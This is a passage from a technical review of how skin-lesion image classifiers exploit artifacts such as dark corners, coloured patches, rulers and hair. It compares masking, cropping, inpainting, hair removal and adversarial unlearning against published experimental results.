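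The loss from the black background was statistically significant, but the gain from the loose crop was not (p = 0.09). Enlargement should help most with the smallest lesions, those covering less than 2% of the picture. For these, Mahbod and colleagues found that accuracy for melanoma was 94.3% with the loose crop and 91.4% without it. Those percentages could come from as few as 35 images, in which case the difference is one lesion.

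Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021), at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), got partly different results in *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs*. They compared masks and crops on three image collections, but only the largest, 7,818 nevi and melanomas from ISIC 2018, gave clear differences. Accuracy was 0.909 with whole images, 0.911 with a crop, 0.882 when a mask covered the outer 30% of the picture, and 0.870 when everything beyond a thin rim around the lesion was black. The researchers took the drop in accuracy from covering the border as confirmation that networks were using something there.

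Their follow-up, *Crop it, but not too much* (2021), undercuts that conclusion. On the same images, with somewhat different final layers in the network, covering the border made no significant difference (0.902 without the mask, 0.898 with it). If the effect depends on such a detail, it is weak evidence about the border in either direction. The other results from the follow-up were:

| Version of the ISIC 2018 images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
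|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.902 | 0.752 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Black background, original scale | 0.885 | 0.762 | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Cropped to the lesion, background kept | 0.926 | 0.801 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Cropped to the lesion, black background | 0.833 | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.915 |

Cropping helped again, although some of the gain may come from the selection of images. Nunnari and colleagues dropped 173 images from the cropped sets because the segmentation model had marked less than an eighth of each one as lesion, and those images may have been harder than average to classify.

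The bottom row conflicts with the Vienna results of Mahbod and colleagues, where cropping made up for the black background. At DFKI, combining cropping with a black background gave the worst result. Poor outlines are one possible reason, since the DFKI segmentation model worked on pictures of only 160 by 160 pixels and a tight crop enlarges any mistake at the edge. But cropping also helped in Vienna when the outlines were automatic, so poor outlines can't be the whole explanation unless DFKI's were much worse.

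Nunnari and colleagues proposed another reason, based on saliency maps. The maps concentrated on the lesion when the networks correctly classified a melanoma, but on the healthy skin, if any was visible, when they correctly classified a nevus. The researchers suggested that a network needs an "area of alternative attention" to support a benign diagnosis, and makes more false alarms without one. This is speculative because such maps are unreliable. A simpler possibility is that the surrounding skin provides a comparison for the lesion's colour and border. Burdick and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018, when they found that keeping a rim of skin helped.

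All these were same-source tests, so a drop in score after masking could mean the loss of medical evidence or of a shortcut.

### Masked training and images from other hospitals

Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, tested masking on external images. They trained classifiers to tell melanomas from nevi on either HAM10000 or the ISIC 2017 images, using whole images or images whose background had been masked out with outlines from a segmentation model. They trained a classifier five times for each of the four combinations and tested it on 200 images from its own source and 488 external images. The external images came from the other training collection, PH2, and university hospitals in Munich and Mannheim.

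The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Test images | Trained on | Balanced accuracy, masked | Balanced accuracy, unmasked | AUC, masked | AUC, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | HAM | 87.6% | 89.4% | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Same source | ISIC | 77.1% | 80.0% | 0.839 | 0.890 |
| All external | HAM | 69.9% | 57.6% | 0.765 | 0.647 |
| All external | ISIC | 78.2% | 77.6% | 0.874 | 0.851 |
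| External: ISIC | HAM | 61.0% | 58.9% | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| External: HAM | ISIC | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.827 | 0.851 |
| External: PH2 | HAM | 84.4% | 63.2% | 0.928 | 0.894 |
| External: PH2 | ISIC | 86.4% | 83.7% | 0.947 | 0.912 |
| External: the two hospitals | HAM | 71.1% | 75.7% | 0.825 | 0.857 |
| External: the two hospitals | ISIC | 68.7% | 74.6% | 0.880 | 0.814 |

Masking slightly lowered scores on images from the same source as the training data and raised them on images from other sources. With HAM training, scores on these outside images rose by more than 12 percentage points. At first sight, this is the pattern a successful remedy should produce.

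However, most of that gain came from PH2. Across the six comparisons on individual external sets, masking raised balanced accuracy in three and lowered it in three, and the same was true of AUC. PH2 was the only set on which both measures improved. On the hospitals' own images, balanced accuracy fell by 4.6 points after training on HAM and by 5.9 after training on ISIC.

Balanced accuracy and AUC diverge most for the ISIC classifiers on the hospital images. Masking lowered their balanced accuracy from 74.6% to 68.7% but raised their AUC from 0.814 to 0.880. The classifiers ranked the lesions better but classified them less accurately, which suggests that their scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Maron and colleagues suspected that the lesion outlines on these images were poor, but had no hand-drawn outlines to check them against. Poor outlines might well explain why the HAM classifiers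 got worse on both measures. For the ISIC classifiers, a misplaced threshold seems more likely, and a hospital could correct that with a modest number of its own labelled images.

A shift in scores also accounts for much of the success on PH2. The unmasked HAM classifiers already ranked PH2 lesions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.894, but they classified most non-melanomas as melanoma (sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 30.9%). About nine in ten PH2 images have dark corners, so if the networks had learned to associate dark corners with melanoma, almost all scores would have risen together, which lowers specificity but barely changes AUC.

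### Dark corners on PH2

To test this idea, Maron and colleagues cropped the whole PH2 images by hand, just enough to remove the dark corners, and reran the unmasked classifiers without retraining them. This kind of crop is common practice, according to *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), although developers can also fill the corners in.

| Unmasked classifier | PH2 images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
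|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM | Original | 95.5% | 30.9% | 63.2% |
| HAM | Corners cropped | 93.5% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| ISIC | Original | 82.0% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| ISIC | Corners cropped | 67.5% | 89.4% | 78.4% |

Masking had gained the HAM classifiers 21 points, and this small crop gained them 16. Most of masking's benefit on PH2 therefore probably came from removing the dark corners, which a developer could have done without discarding the skin around the lesion.

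Removing the dark corners improved the HAM classifiers and made the ISIC classifiers worse, but the two results are compatible. Both types of classifier flagged fewer lesions as melanoma, as expected if both had associated dark corners with it. The HAM classifiers had been flagging far too many lesions, so flagging fewer improved their performance. The ISIC classifiers had been close to a good balance between false alarms and missed melanomas, apparently in part because of the corners, and now missed more melanomas. A developer who looked only at balanced accuracy would conclude that the ISIC classifiers did not rely on dark corners, or even that the corners were useful.

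Maron and colleagues caution that the corners may not account for the whole effect, because cropping also changes the resolution, distorts the picture and may cut off part of a lesion. Pasting dark corners onto pictures without them would have been a useful check.

### Dependence on the shape of the mask

Masking removes artifacts from the background, but it also adds a new one, the edge of the mask. Maron and colleagues found signs that their classifiers had come to depend on this edge. They replaced the automatic outlines in the test images with an expert dermatologist's outlines, which are included in PH2, and changed nothing else. They expected the dermatologist's outlines to work about as well as the automatic ones.

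Balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.0% for the HAM classifiers and from 86.4% to 76.1% for the ISIC classifiers. Almost all of the ISIC drop came from specificity, which fell from 82.4% to 63.2% because the new outlines led the classifiers to mistake many more nevi for melanomas.

The two sets of outlines were fairly similar. The automatic ones scored 0.81 on the Jaccard index, which divides the area two outlines share by the total area they cover. This version of the index counts any score below 0.65 as zero, so the typical overlap was probably higher than 0.81.

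Maron and colleagues suggest that a segmentation model draws masks in its own style. It may, for example, always include a certain amount of skin or draw unusually smooth edges. A classifier trained only on such masks could learn to use these details and perform worse on masks in another style. If the model also drew wider margins around faint lesions than around dark ones, the width of the margin would predict the diagnosis, and masking would have replaced one shortcut with another. The experiment doesn't establish that masking creates such a shortcut, because the classifier may have done worse on the dermatologist's outlines only because they differed from the masks it was trained on.

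The Vienna experiments support the same conclusion. Mahbod and colleagues gave one network the whole image plus the lesion outline as a separate input. When automatic outlines replaced hand-drawn ones at test time, its AUC for melanoma dropped from 0.872 to 0.812, and its sensitivity from 58.1% to 36.7%. The same switch lowered AUC by 0.025 to 0.035 for networks given images with a black background, and changed it by at most 0.007 for networks given a plain rectangular crop. A rectangle contains far less information about how someone drew the outline, which is a good practical reason to prefer cropping.

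### Averaged backgrounds on trap sets

Bissoto and colleagues tested reliance more directly by training two networks on the 2020 trap set, with and without averaged backgrounds. They also tested the networks on dermoscopic images from the Interactive Atlas.

| Network | Background | AUC, trap test | AUC, Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Original | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| ResNet18 | Averaged | 0.624 | 0.705 |
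| Inceptionv4 | Original | 0.526 | 0.785 |
| Inceptionv4 | Averaged | 0.558 | 0.724 |

ResNet18, the smaller network, went from scoring worse than guessing on the trap test to scoring clearly better, which suggests that much of what misled it must have been in the background. Inceptionv4 gained only 0.032, not much more than the variation between runs, so the same treatment removed little of its reliance on artifacts.

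Neither network came close to the 0.815 that Inceptionv4 reached with averaged backgrounds on an ordinary split. Some of that gap is due to the harder training set. The rest suggests the networks still used cues that averaging leaves in place, such as hair across the lesion or the lesion's position. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that editing the background can't fully remove the influence of artifacts and that a solution has to act on the network's internal features instead.

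On the Atlas, both networks did worse with averaged backgrounds. The same happened after ordinary training, where Inceptionv4 fell from 0.835 to 0.771. Imprecise outlines may be partly responsible, since the Atlas has no hand-drawn ones and the researchers used a segmentation model instead. ISIC's dark corners and style of ruler are also rare in the Atlas, so a network that relies on them loses little there, and removing the background brings little benefit to offset the harm.

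### Whether the surrounding skin matters

Attia and Mukherjee hold that the healthy skin around a lesion carries no diagnostic information, so they reject the main objection to strict masking, which is that it discards medical evidence. They also hold that the tone of this skin can become a shortcut if one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin.

Clinical practice suggests that they are right about tone but wrong about the surroundings in general. Maron and colleagues list two signs of higher risk outside the lesion: more blood vessels in the nearby skin, and aged or sun-damaged skin. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) notes that tightly framed photographs made it hard to evaluate sun damage and other pigmented lesions nearby. The surrounding skin also provides a comparison for the lesion's colour, and Mahbod and colleagues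 cite work by Celebi and colleagues in which colour relative to the background was an important feature.

The same patch of skin can be both evidence and a shortcut. Sun damage is associated with a higher risk of skin cancer wherever the patient lives, but in HAM10000 it also helps to identify the clinic, and therefore the local mix of diagnoses. Only the association with cancer risk holds at a new hospital. A mask cannot remove the information about the clinic and keep the information about risk, because both come from the same pixels.

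A high score from the background also can't settle whether a classifier relies on artifacts. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on small patches from the corners of HAM10000 images, which showed mostly plain skin and no lesion, and accuracy remained high. Accuracy can be misleadingly high on this collection because about two thirds of the images are nevi, but the result fits the older finding that the surroundings help predict the label. They could help through sun damage, skin tone, lighting or the camera.

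The losses on external images are more relevant, since a shortcut should help less there. Masking lowered balanced accuracy at the Munich and Mannheim hospitals, and averaging lowered AUC on the Atlas. Both results would be expected if the skin carries useful evidence. But both relied on automatic outlines, and the hospital result for the ISIC classifiers reverses when measured by AUC. The objection is medically plausible, but these experiments don't show how much useful evidence is lost with the skin.

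A loose rectangular crop looks like the most sensible compromise. It enlarges the lesion, removes most rulers and dark corners, keeps some context and adds no artificial edge, but it leaves in any artifact close to the lesion. The best evidence for it comes from Mahbod and colleagues, who tested on images from the same source as their training data and did not measure reliance on artifacts.

Another option is to mask the artifact and keep the skin. In November 2026, Wegley and colleagues published pixel-level masks of the ink, dark corners, hair and rulers in the ISIC 2019 images, which a developer could use to delete only those areas. The deleted areas would then need to be filled with something that looks like skin, because a black strip in the shape of a ruler is as easy to recognise as the ruler.

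## Inpainting patches and dark corners, and removing hair

Inpainting replaces only the pixels that show the artifact with something that looks like skin. It keeps the surroundings that a crop or a mask would discard, and it can remove hair and ink that lie across the lesion. But the developer has to choose which artifact to remove and locate it in every image, whereas a crop removes artifacts whether or not the developer knows about them.

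### How inpainting works and where it fails

The developer begins by marking the artifact's pixels. For coloured patches, Nauta and colleagues used masks that Rieger and colleagues had published. An algorithm had divided each picture into small areas of similar colour, and the masks covered the areas far from an average skin tone. Colour works well for finding bright patches, but searching for dark pixels is an unreliable way to find dark corners, because a dark lesion that touches the rim looks like part of it. If the search misses an artifact, the shortcut stays in the training data, and if it marks part of a lesion as an artifact, the next steps erase medical evidence.

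The developer then widens the mask by a few pixels. A filling program takes its colours from the edge of the hole, so if the mask leaves a thin blue rim of the patch uncovered, the program can paint the patch back in. Nauta and colleagues found that the published masks did not always cover the whole patch. They enlarged each one with an ellipse of 9 by 9 pixels, which adds about four pixels on every side. This does little harm beside the lesion but more across it, where the same widening would replace a 5-pixel hair with a 13-pixel strip of invented skin.

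Simple filling programs work inward from the edge of the hole. A popular one is Telea's method, which Bansal and Sundaramurthy (2023), in *Integrated convolutional neural network for skin cancer classification*, used to remove hair. It estimates each missing pixel p from the known pixels q close to it:

I(p) = Σ w(p,q) × [I(q) + ∇I(q) · (p − q)] / Σ w(p,q)

Here I is brightness, ∇I(q) is the rate at which brightness changes around q, and w is a weight that favours nearby pixels. If a known pixel two pixels from p has a brightness of 150, and brightness rises by 3 per pixel towards p, its estimate for p is 156. The program averages the estimates from all the neighbours, then moves one pixel further in and treats the pixels it has just filled as known. This works well for a thin hair. In a wide hole, each ring of pixels depends on earlier guesses, and the result tends to be a smear without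 the fine texture of skin.

A neural network can generate texture instead. Nauta and colleagues started with a network trained to repair photographs of celebrity faces. They trained it further by cutting random elliptical holes near the edges of skin images and having it fill them. None of these images contained patches, so the network could learn to fill the holes only with skin.

Newer systems use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, but these also make mistakes. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) used one to replace whole lesions with healthy skin. The researchers discarded 25 of 334 results for visible faults, even though they had hand-drawn masks, which they widened and blurred at the edges. They discarded more with automatic masks. Checking every result by eye is feasible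 for a few hundred images but hardly for 25,000.

The last step is to retrain the classifier on the cleaned images, because filling the holes doesn't change the classifier. Retraining breaks the link between the removed artifact and the diagnosis, but it leaves every other artifact's link in place and may add a new one. If patches appear only beside benign lesions, the generated skin that replaces them will also appear only beside benign lesions.

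### Coloured patches

The fullest test of this pipeline on skin lesions is the 2021 experiment by Nauta and colleagues. They collected 21,804 images from the ISIC archive, 2,506 of malignant lesions and 19,298 of benign ones. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. The researchers used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing.

Their classifier was VGG16, a standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs. They froze the layers that extract visual features and trained only the final layers, which combine those features into a diagnosis. They trained one network on the original images and another, with the same design, on the same images with the patches inpainted. They then removed patches from benign test images and pasted patches into malignant ones.

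| Test images | Original: sensitivity | Original: specificity | Retrained: sensitivity | Retrained: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patches | – | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| The same images, patches inpainted | – | 0.788 | – | 0.993 |
| Malignant, no patches | 0.886 | – | 0.839 | – |
| The same images, patches pasted in | 0.191 | – | 0.512 | – |
| All images without patches | 0.902 | 0.537 | 0.868 | 0.586 |
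| The same images, random areas inpainted | 0.870 | 0.559 | 0.793 | 0.632 |

Removing the patches caused the original network to misclassify about one in five of the benign lesions as malignant, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the retrained network. The predicted probability changed by an average of 0.268 for the original network and 0.044 for the retrained one (mean absolute deviation). By this test alone, retraining nearly ended the reliance on patches.

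Pasting patches into images of 361 malignant lesions made both networks miss many more of them. The original network caught about 320 without a patch and only 69 with one. The retrained network caught about 303 without a patch and 185 with one. Inpainting the training images therefore roughly halved the number of detections lost to a patch, but a patch could still make the network miss more than 100 cancers it would otherwise have caught.

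The results differ because removing a patch gives the retrained network a familiar kind of image, while pasting one in adds an object that was absent from its training and that it hasn't learned to ignore. A large coloured disc still activates the frozen features for colours, curves and edges, and the final layers combine these using weights learned from images without patches. Nauta and colleagues also thought unfamiliarity was a plausible cause. They had ruled out the simplest alternative, that the patches hid useful skin, because filling the same areas with generated skin caused no comparable drop.

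Unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain why the errors were so one-sided, though. The pasted patch lowered the retrained network's probability of malignancy in 93.4% of the images, whereas an object that was only unfamiliar might have raised it as often as it lowered it. Perhaps the discs share some general feature with benign images. Alternatively, the masks may have missed some patches, or parts of them, leaving a few coloured discs in the retraining images, always beside benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggested examining which kinds of patch caused the largest changes, which might help to distinguish between these explanations.

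Filtering patch images out of the training data does not fully remove the effect either. In the S²COPE experiment, pasted patches still misled a classifier trained on the filtered data. Besides cleaning the training images, clinic staff would also have to keep patches out of new pictures or have software remove them before the classifier runs.

Retraining made little difference to diagnosis on images that had no patches to begin with. Sensitivity fell by 3.4 percentage points and specificity rose by 4.9, so balanced accuracy went from 72.0% to 72.7%. Nauta and colleagues took all their test images from the same archive as the training images, so their experiment can't show whether the retrained network would do better at another hospital.

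### Whether the fill becomes a new shortcut

Nauta and colleagues worried that they might have replaced one artifact with another. In their cleaned training data, generated skin appeared in 46% of the benign images and in no malignant ones, as the patches had. A network that could recognise the generated skin could use it as an equally reliable shortcut.

They saw little evidence of this, as the retrained network classified benign images about equally well with the original patches and with the fill. But this comparison offers limited reassurance, because the pasting test had shown that a patch still pushed this network toward a benign diagnosis. The network could have called the images benign because of the patch in one version and the fill in the other.

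Inpainting random areas of patch-free images is a better check, and the results give some support to the worry that the retrained network may have partly learned to associate generated skin with benign lesions. Sensitivity fell by 3.2 points in the original network and 7.5 in the retrained one, equivalent to missing about 16 and 37 more of the 492 malignant lesions. Specificity rose by 2.2 and 4.6 points, respectively. Both networks moved toward benign diagnoses, and the retrained one moved about twice as far by these measures.

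This is only a hint, because Nauta and colleagues reported one network of each kind, and the retrained one may have scored more lesions close to the threshold, where a small change flips the decision. Their other control also counts against a strong effect, since filling the exact areas where patches had been pasted barely changed the predictions for malignant lesions.

A larger discrepancy in the same results suggests that the retrained network had found a different cue. It correctly classified 99.3% of the benign lesions whose patches had been inpainted, but only 58.6% of the benign lesions that had never had a patch. The original network also did better on the inpainted images (78.8%) than on those that had never had a patch (53.7%), and Nauta and colleagues suggested that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are more clearly benign. But retraining widened the gap, raising specificity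 by 20.5 points on the inpainted images and by only 4.9 on the others.

The retrained network must have learned something that those images have in common. It could be a real property of the lesions, which would be harmless. It could also be the lighting, the camera or the type of patient at the clinics that used the patches, in which case the network now relies on another sign of the clinic instead of the patch. The fill could contribute too, though the control suggests it is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Testing the network on patch-free images from the same clinics would help separate the fill from the other explanations.

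In a few images, the random inpainting happened to cover ruler marks, and the predicted probability of malignancy dropped, which suggests that the classifier also relied on rulers. Inpainting patches leaves rulers in the images, and Nauta and colleagues did not measure whether the retrained network relied on them more than the original did.

Nauta and colleagues proposed, but did not try, a fairly simple safeguard against the fill becoming a shortcut. If the developer also inpaints random areas in other training images, including malignant ones, generated skin no longer predicts the diagnosis. This seems worth doing routinely, because their network could only reweight features learned from everyday photographs, and one that trains all its layers could probably detect much subtler traces of a filling program.

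### Dark corners

Dark corners are harder to inpaint than patches because they can cover half the picture. In *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, Pewton and Yap (2022) labelled the artifacts in 9,810 ISIC images, half of them melanomas, and found dark corners in 2,631. In the training portion, dark corners appeared in 1,657 images of melanomas and 451 of other lesions, making them 3.7 times as common with melanomas.

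Their program finds the corners by separating dark pixels from light ones and tracing the largest outline, which usually follows the round edge of the lens. A dark lesion that reaches this edge dents the outline, and a mask with that dent would cover part of the lesion. The program therefore draws the smallest circle that encloses the whole outline, then shrinks the circle's radius by two pixels so that the mask also covers the shaded rim where skin fades into black.

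If the dark area is large, the program first trims the black margins and enlarges what remains with a neural network that sharpens detail. Trimming can't remove all of the dark area, because a circle that just touches the sides of a square covers only 78.5% of it. An inpainting program has to fill the remaining fifth or so of the picture with made-up pixels.

Removing the dark corners changed classification only marginally in the 2022 study. The result is ambiguous because the corners were also far more common in validation images of melanomas than in those of other lesions. A network that used them as a shortcut would score lower once they were removed, and that drop could cancel out an improvement in how well it classified lesions by their own features.

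The follow-up study, *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, avoided this problem with a new split of 10,250 images. The 6,126 training and validation images had no dark corners, while all 4,124 test images did. Melanomas made up half of each set and half of each size category in the test set. The researchers trained a network from scratch on the clean images, then ran it on the test images before and after removing the dark corners, without retraining it. The table gives the results with Telea's filling method. Another method, Navier-Stokes, gave similar results.

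| Share of the picture that is dark | Test images | Sensitivity, before → after removal | Specificity, before → after removal | AUC, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 484 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| 1–24% | 1,818 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.62 |
| 25–49% | 976 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| 50% or more | 846 | 0.99 → 0.72 | 0.01 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.68 |
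| All | 4,124 | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.23 → 0.34 | 0.61 → 0.65 |

With the largest corners, the network called almost every lesion a melanoma. After they were filled in, it correctly classified about 200 more of the 423 benign lesions but missed about 110 more of the 423 melanomas. AUC also rose by 0.10, so the network ranked the lesions better rather than just flagging fewer of them. Some of the improvement may come from enlarging the lesion, because the removal method trims the black margins of large corners. Most corners covered less than a quarter of the picture, and removing those brought no benefit.

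The network had never seen a dark corner, so it can't have learned that dark corners go with melanoma. The researchers suggested that it had learned a more general rule, since many melanomas are dark brown or black. Similarly, patches still misled a network trained without them. Keeping an artifact out of the training images prevents a network from learning a link between that artifact and the diagnosis, but an object that resembles a real sign of disease can still mislead it. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* also cites an experiment by Sies and colleagues in which a commercial classifier's specificity was significantly lower on images with large dark corners, but not small or medium ones.

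Dark corners explain only a small part of the network's poor performance on this test set. Its AUC was 0.88 on validation images without corners but only 0.65 on test images where the dark area covered less than 1% of the picture. The test images must also have been harder or less familiar in other ways, which filling in the corners can't correct. They may have come from different clinics or devices. The researchers also had to add 1,493 benign images that an earlier curated set had left out to balance the classes, and this may have contributed to the drop.

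When the researchers increased the contrast in the dark areas, many showed faint patterns spreading outward from the edge of the lens, probably caused by light leaking from the dermatoscope's ring of lamps. A network could in principle use these patterns to recognise a device. Inpainting the whole dark area would remove them, an advantage over leaving it nearly black. The researchers preferred to add artificial dark corners to the training images, although for the largest corners this gave a lower AUC (0.63) than filling them in (0.68).

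### Hair removal algorithms

Developers have been trying to remove hair for longer than any other artifact. Lee and colleagues introduced the classic program, DullRazor, in 1997. It finds thin dark lines, replaces them with colours from the skin on either side, and smooths the result.

The search uses an operation called closing. The program replaces each pixel with the brightest one in a small window around it, and then replaces each of the new values with the darkest in its window. Suppose a row of skin pixels has a hair in the middle, and the window is three pixels wide:

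- Original brightness: 180, 182, 60, 181, 179
- Brightest in each window: 182, 182, 182, 181, 181
- Darkest of those in each window: 182, 182, 181, 181, 181
- Difference from the original: 2, 0, 121, 0, 2

The closed version no longer contains the hair, so the difference is large only where the hair was. A threshold of 10 would mark only that pixel. Interpolating between its neighbours gives 181.5, which blends in with the skin. DullRazor searches in several directions to catch hairs at different angles, and checks that each candidate is long and thin before replacing it.

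Closing leaves a broad dark area such as a mole mostly intact, but it erases any dark detail narrower than the window. In *The effect of hair removal and filtering on melanoma detection*, Quishpe-Usca, Cuenca-Dominguez and colleagues (2024) used a window 17 pixels wide on pictures of 300 by 300 pixels and did not describe a check for long, thin shapes. A dark dot or line up to about 5% of the picture's width could count as hair. Dermatologists look for such dots and fine brown lines when they examine a mole. *System for the Recognizing of Pigmented Skin Lesions* lists as a significant drawback of DullRazor that it distorts a lesion's dark areas, which can change diagnostic signs. The method also misses hair that is lighter than the skin.

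Neural networks can learn from examples to tell hair from pigment. *An Encoder-Decoder CNN for Hair Removal in Dermoscopic Images* (2020) presented what its authors believed was the first convolutional network for this task. The encoder compresses the image, and the decoder rebuilds it without the hair. Training requires images of the same lesion with and without hair. Because real pairs are scarce, the researchers drew artificial hair on dermoscopic images and used the originals as the correct answers. Other networks, such as the hair detector in *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout* (2025), only mark the hair, and another program fills in the marked areas.

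Researchers usually judge these programs by how closely the repaired image resembles the original. *Advancing dermoscopy through a synthetic hair benchmark dataset* provides images with artificial hair for such comparisons. This way of judging repairs is common across medical imaging. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) reviewed 18 studies of artifact removal and summarised results with measures such as SSIM, the structural similarity index, which equals 1 when two images are identical.

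A high similarity score is a poor guide to how a classifier will respond to an edited image. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images, the median SSIM between the edited and original versions was 0.925, yet the original network's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. A hair removal program could also score well while erasing the few fine lines that matter for the diagnosis.

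### Whether hair removal improves diagnosis

*Don't Tear Your Hair Out* (2021) reports that three common networks, tested with varying amounts of hair, were robust under realistic conditions. Of the hair studies, it comes closest to testing whether classifiers rely on hair, and it suggests that removing hair would make little difference for most pictures.

Very dense hair may be different. *Influence of hair presence on dermoscopic image analysis by AI* (2024) sorted the 10,015 images of HAM10000 by how much hair covered them. Performance was best with a little hair and dropped significantly when hair was abundant. For vascular lesions, which arise from blood vessels, one measure fell from 0.515 to 0.115, but HAM10000 has only 142 such lesions, and few of them can have had dense hair. The study also compared different lesions on different patients, so hair may not have caused the whole drop.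 Even if it did, the network may have performed worse because hair hid the lesions, not because it had learned to link hair with a diagnosis.

Bansal and Sundaramurthy tested hair removal under more controlled conditions. They took 5,000 HAM10000 images with little or no hair, superimposed real hair cut from other pictures, and then removed it with a closing filter and Telea's method. Removal raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for one network and by 1.8 to 1.9 for two others. Apparently they added hair without regard to the diagnosis, so it could hide a lesion but could not serve as a shortcut. The gain is therefore evidence that removal partly repairs heavy obstruction, but not that it reduces reliance on hair.

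With natural amounts of hair, the gains are smaller still. Quishpe-Usca and colleagues trained an AlexNet network on about 10,000 ISIC images, using either the originals or versions with hair removed and one of four noise filters applied. Accuracy was 91.1% with the originals and between 90.0% and 91.3% with the processed versions. Only one of the four filters improved accuracy, by 0.2 points, while sensitivity fell from 87.6% to 87.0%. These results don't support much more than "no clear effect", although the researchers concluded that filtering and hair removal help. They also didn't test hair removal alone, so they can't separate its effect from that of the filters.

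Pasaoglu and Demirkan (2026), in *Hairless Image Preprocessing for Accurate Skin Lesion Detection and Segmentation*, used the same image collection with five newer networks. All five improved after hair removal, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The test set was 15% of the images, about 1,500, so the gains amount to roughly 2 to 17 images. It is mildly encouraging that all five improved, but without repeated training runs, such differences are hard to tell from chance. Their program finds hair by detecting sharp edges, and they describe no step that distinguishes hair edges from lesion edges, so it may also have smoothed some lesion borders.

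None of the three removal studies measured reliance on artifacts, and none used images from another source. Their accuracy figures would be hard to interpret even if they were more precise. In an ordinary split of ISIC 2019, hair is weakly associated with benign lesions, so removing hair could lower accuracy by taking away a small shortcut and also raise accuracy by uncovering more of the lesion.

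A filter that removes hair by looking for thin dark lines will tend to delete ruler tick marks too. Because rulers are associated with malignant lesions, the filter may remove two shortcuts at once, one favoring a malignant prediction and the other a benign one. The net effect on accuracy could be close to zero even if the network had relied on both, but a trap set could expose that reliance.

### Artifact masks for ISIC 2019

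The masks that Wegley and colleagues released in 2026 make better experiments possible because developers no longer have to locate the artifacts in ISIC 2019 themselves. The quality of the masks varies by artifact. Annotators painted the ink masks by hand, and three reviewers checked them. For dark corners, annotators fitted a circle by hand to the clear part of each picture, and two reviewers checked the results.

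A neural network called ChimeraNet drew the masks for hair and rulers, and annotators corrected them where they judged it necessary. On HAM10000, ChimeraNet had scored 0.65 on the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap. Small errors can lower this index sharply for thin objects. If a hair is three pixels wide and its mask is shifted sideways by one pixel, they share two pixels out of a combined four, and the index is 0.5. Widening the mask slightly would fix such errors, but it would not cover hairs that the network missed entirely.

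Wegley and colleagues did not train or test a classifier. Other researchers could use their masks to repeat the patch experiment on ink and dark corners, which, unlike patches, appear beside both benign and malignant lesions. They could inpaint the artifact in test images, measure how much the original and retrained networks change their predictions, and then do the same for artifacts that were left in the training images. If a network retrained without dark corners changed its predictions more than the original did when ink or rulers were removed, its reliance would have shifted to those artifacts.

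The masks also offer a good control for traces left by inpainting. A researcher could take the shape of a ruler or ink mark from one image and inpaint that shape in another image without the artifact. If the classifier's output changes, the cause is the fill or the loss of the skin beneath it, not the removal of an artifact.

Removing only the rulers will take extra work, because the release puts hair and ruler marks in the same mask file. It has no masks for coloured patches, gel bubbles or gel borders, so anyone repeating the 2021 experiment on patches still has to find the patches separately.

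## Adversarial unlearning of artifact labels

Adversarial unlearning trains the network so that its internal features contain as little information as possible about whether an artifact is present. Unlike cropping and inpainting, it doesn't change the image. The developer has to label each training image for the artifact but doesn't have to mark any pixels. In principle, the method can therefore handle hair, ink and bubbles that lie across the lesion.

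### Two heads on one set of features

The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers. A diagnosis head uses those numbers to predict whether the lesion is malignant, and an artifact head uses the same numbers to predict whether, say, a ruler is present. The artifact head is trained to detect rulers, while the extractor is trained to make the artifact head fail and the diagnosis head succeed. If the numbers no longer contain information about the ruler, the diagnosis head can't use it.

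Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, started from mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the artifact:

I(artifact; features) = H(artifact) − H(artifact | features)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term depends only on the image set, so training can lower the mutual information only by raising the second term, the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. Nobody can calculate that term directly, so the method estimates it from the artifact head's predictions. The full loss, averaged over the training images, is:

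L = L(diagnosis) + λ × Σ q ln q − μ × L(artifact)

L(diagnosis) and L(artifact) are the prediction errors of the two heads, q is the probability the artifact head assigns to each possible answer, and λ and μ are weights the developer chooses. Training adjusts the extractor and the diagnosis head to minimize this total, and adjusts the artifact head to minimize only L(artifact).

The middle term, the entropy term, is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325 if the artifact head gives a 90% chance of a ruler. If it gives 50%, the term is −0.693, the lowest possible value for two answers. The term therefore trains the extractor to produce features that keep the artifact head's prediction near 50%.

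The last term works through gradient reversal. In ordinary training, an error signal travels backward through the network and adjusts each layer to reduce the error. A gradient reversal layer between the artifact head and the extractor multiplies this signal by a negative number. As a result, training makes the head better at finding rulers and the extractor worse at representing them.

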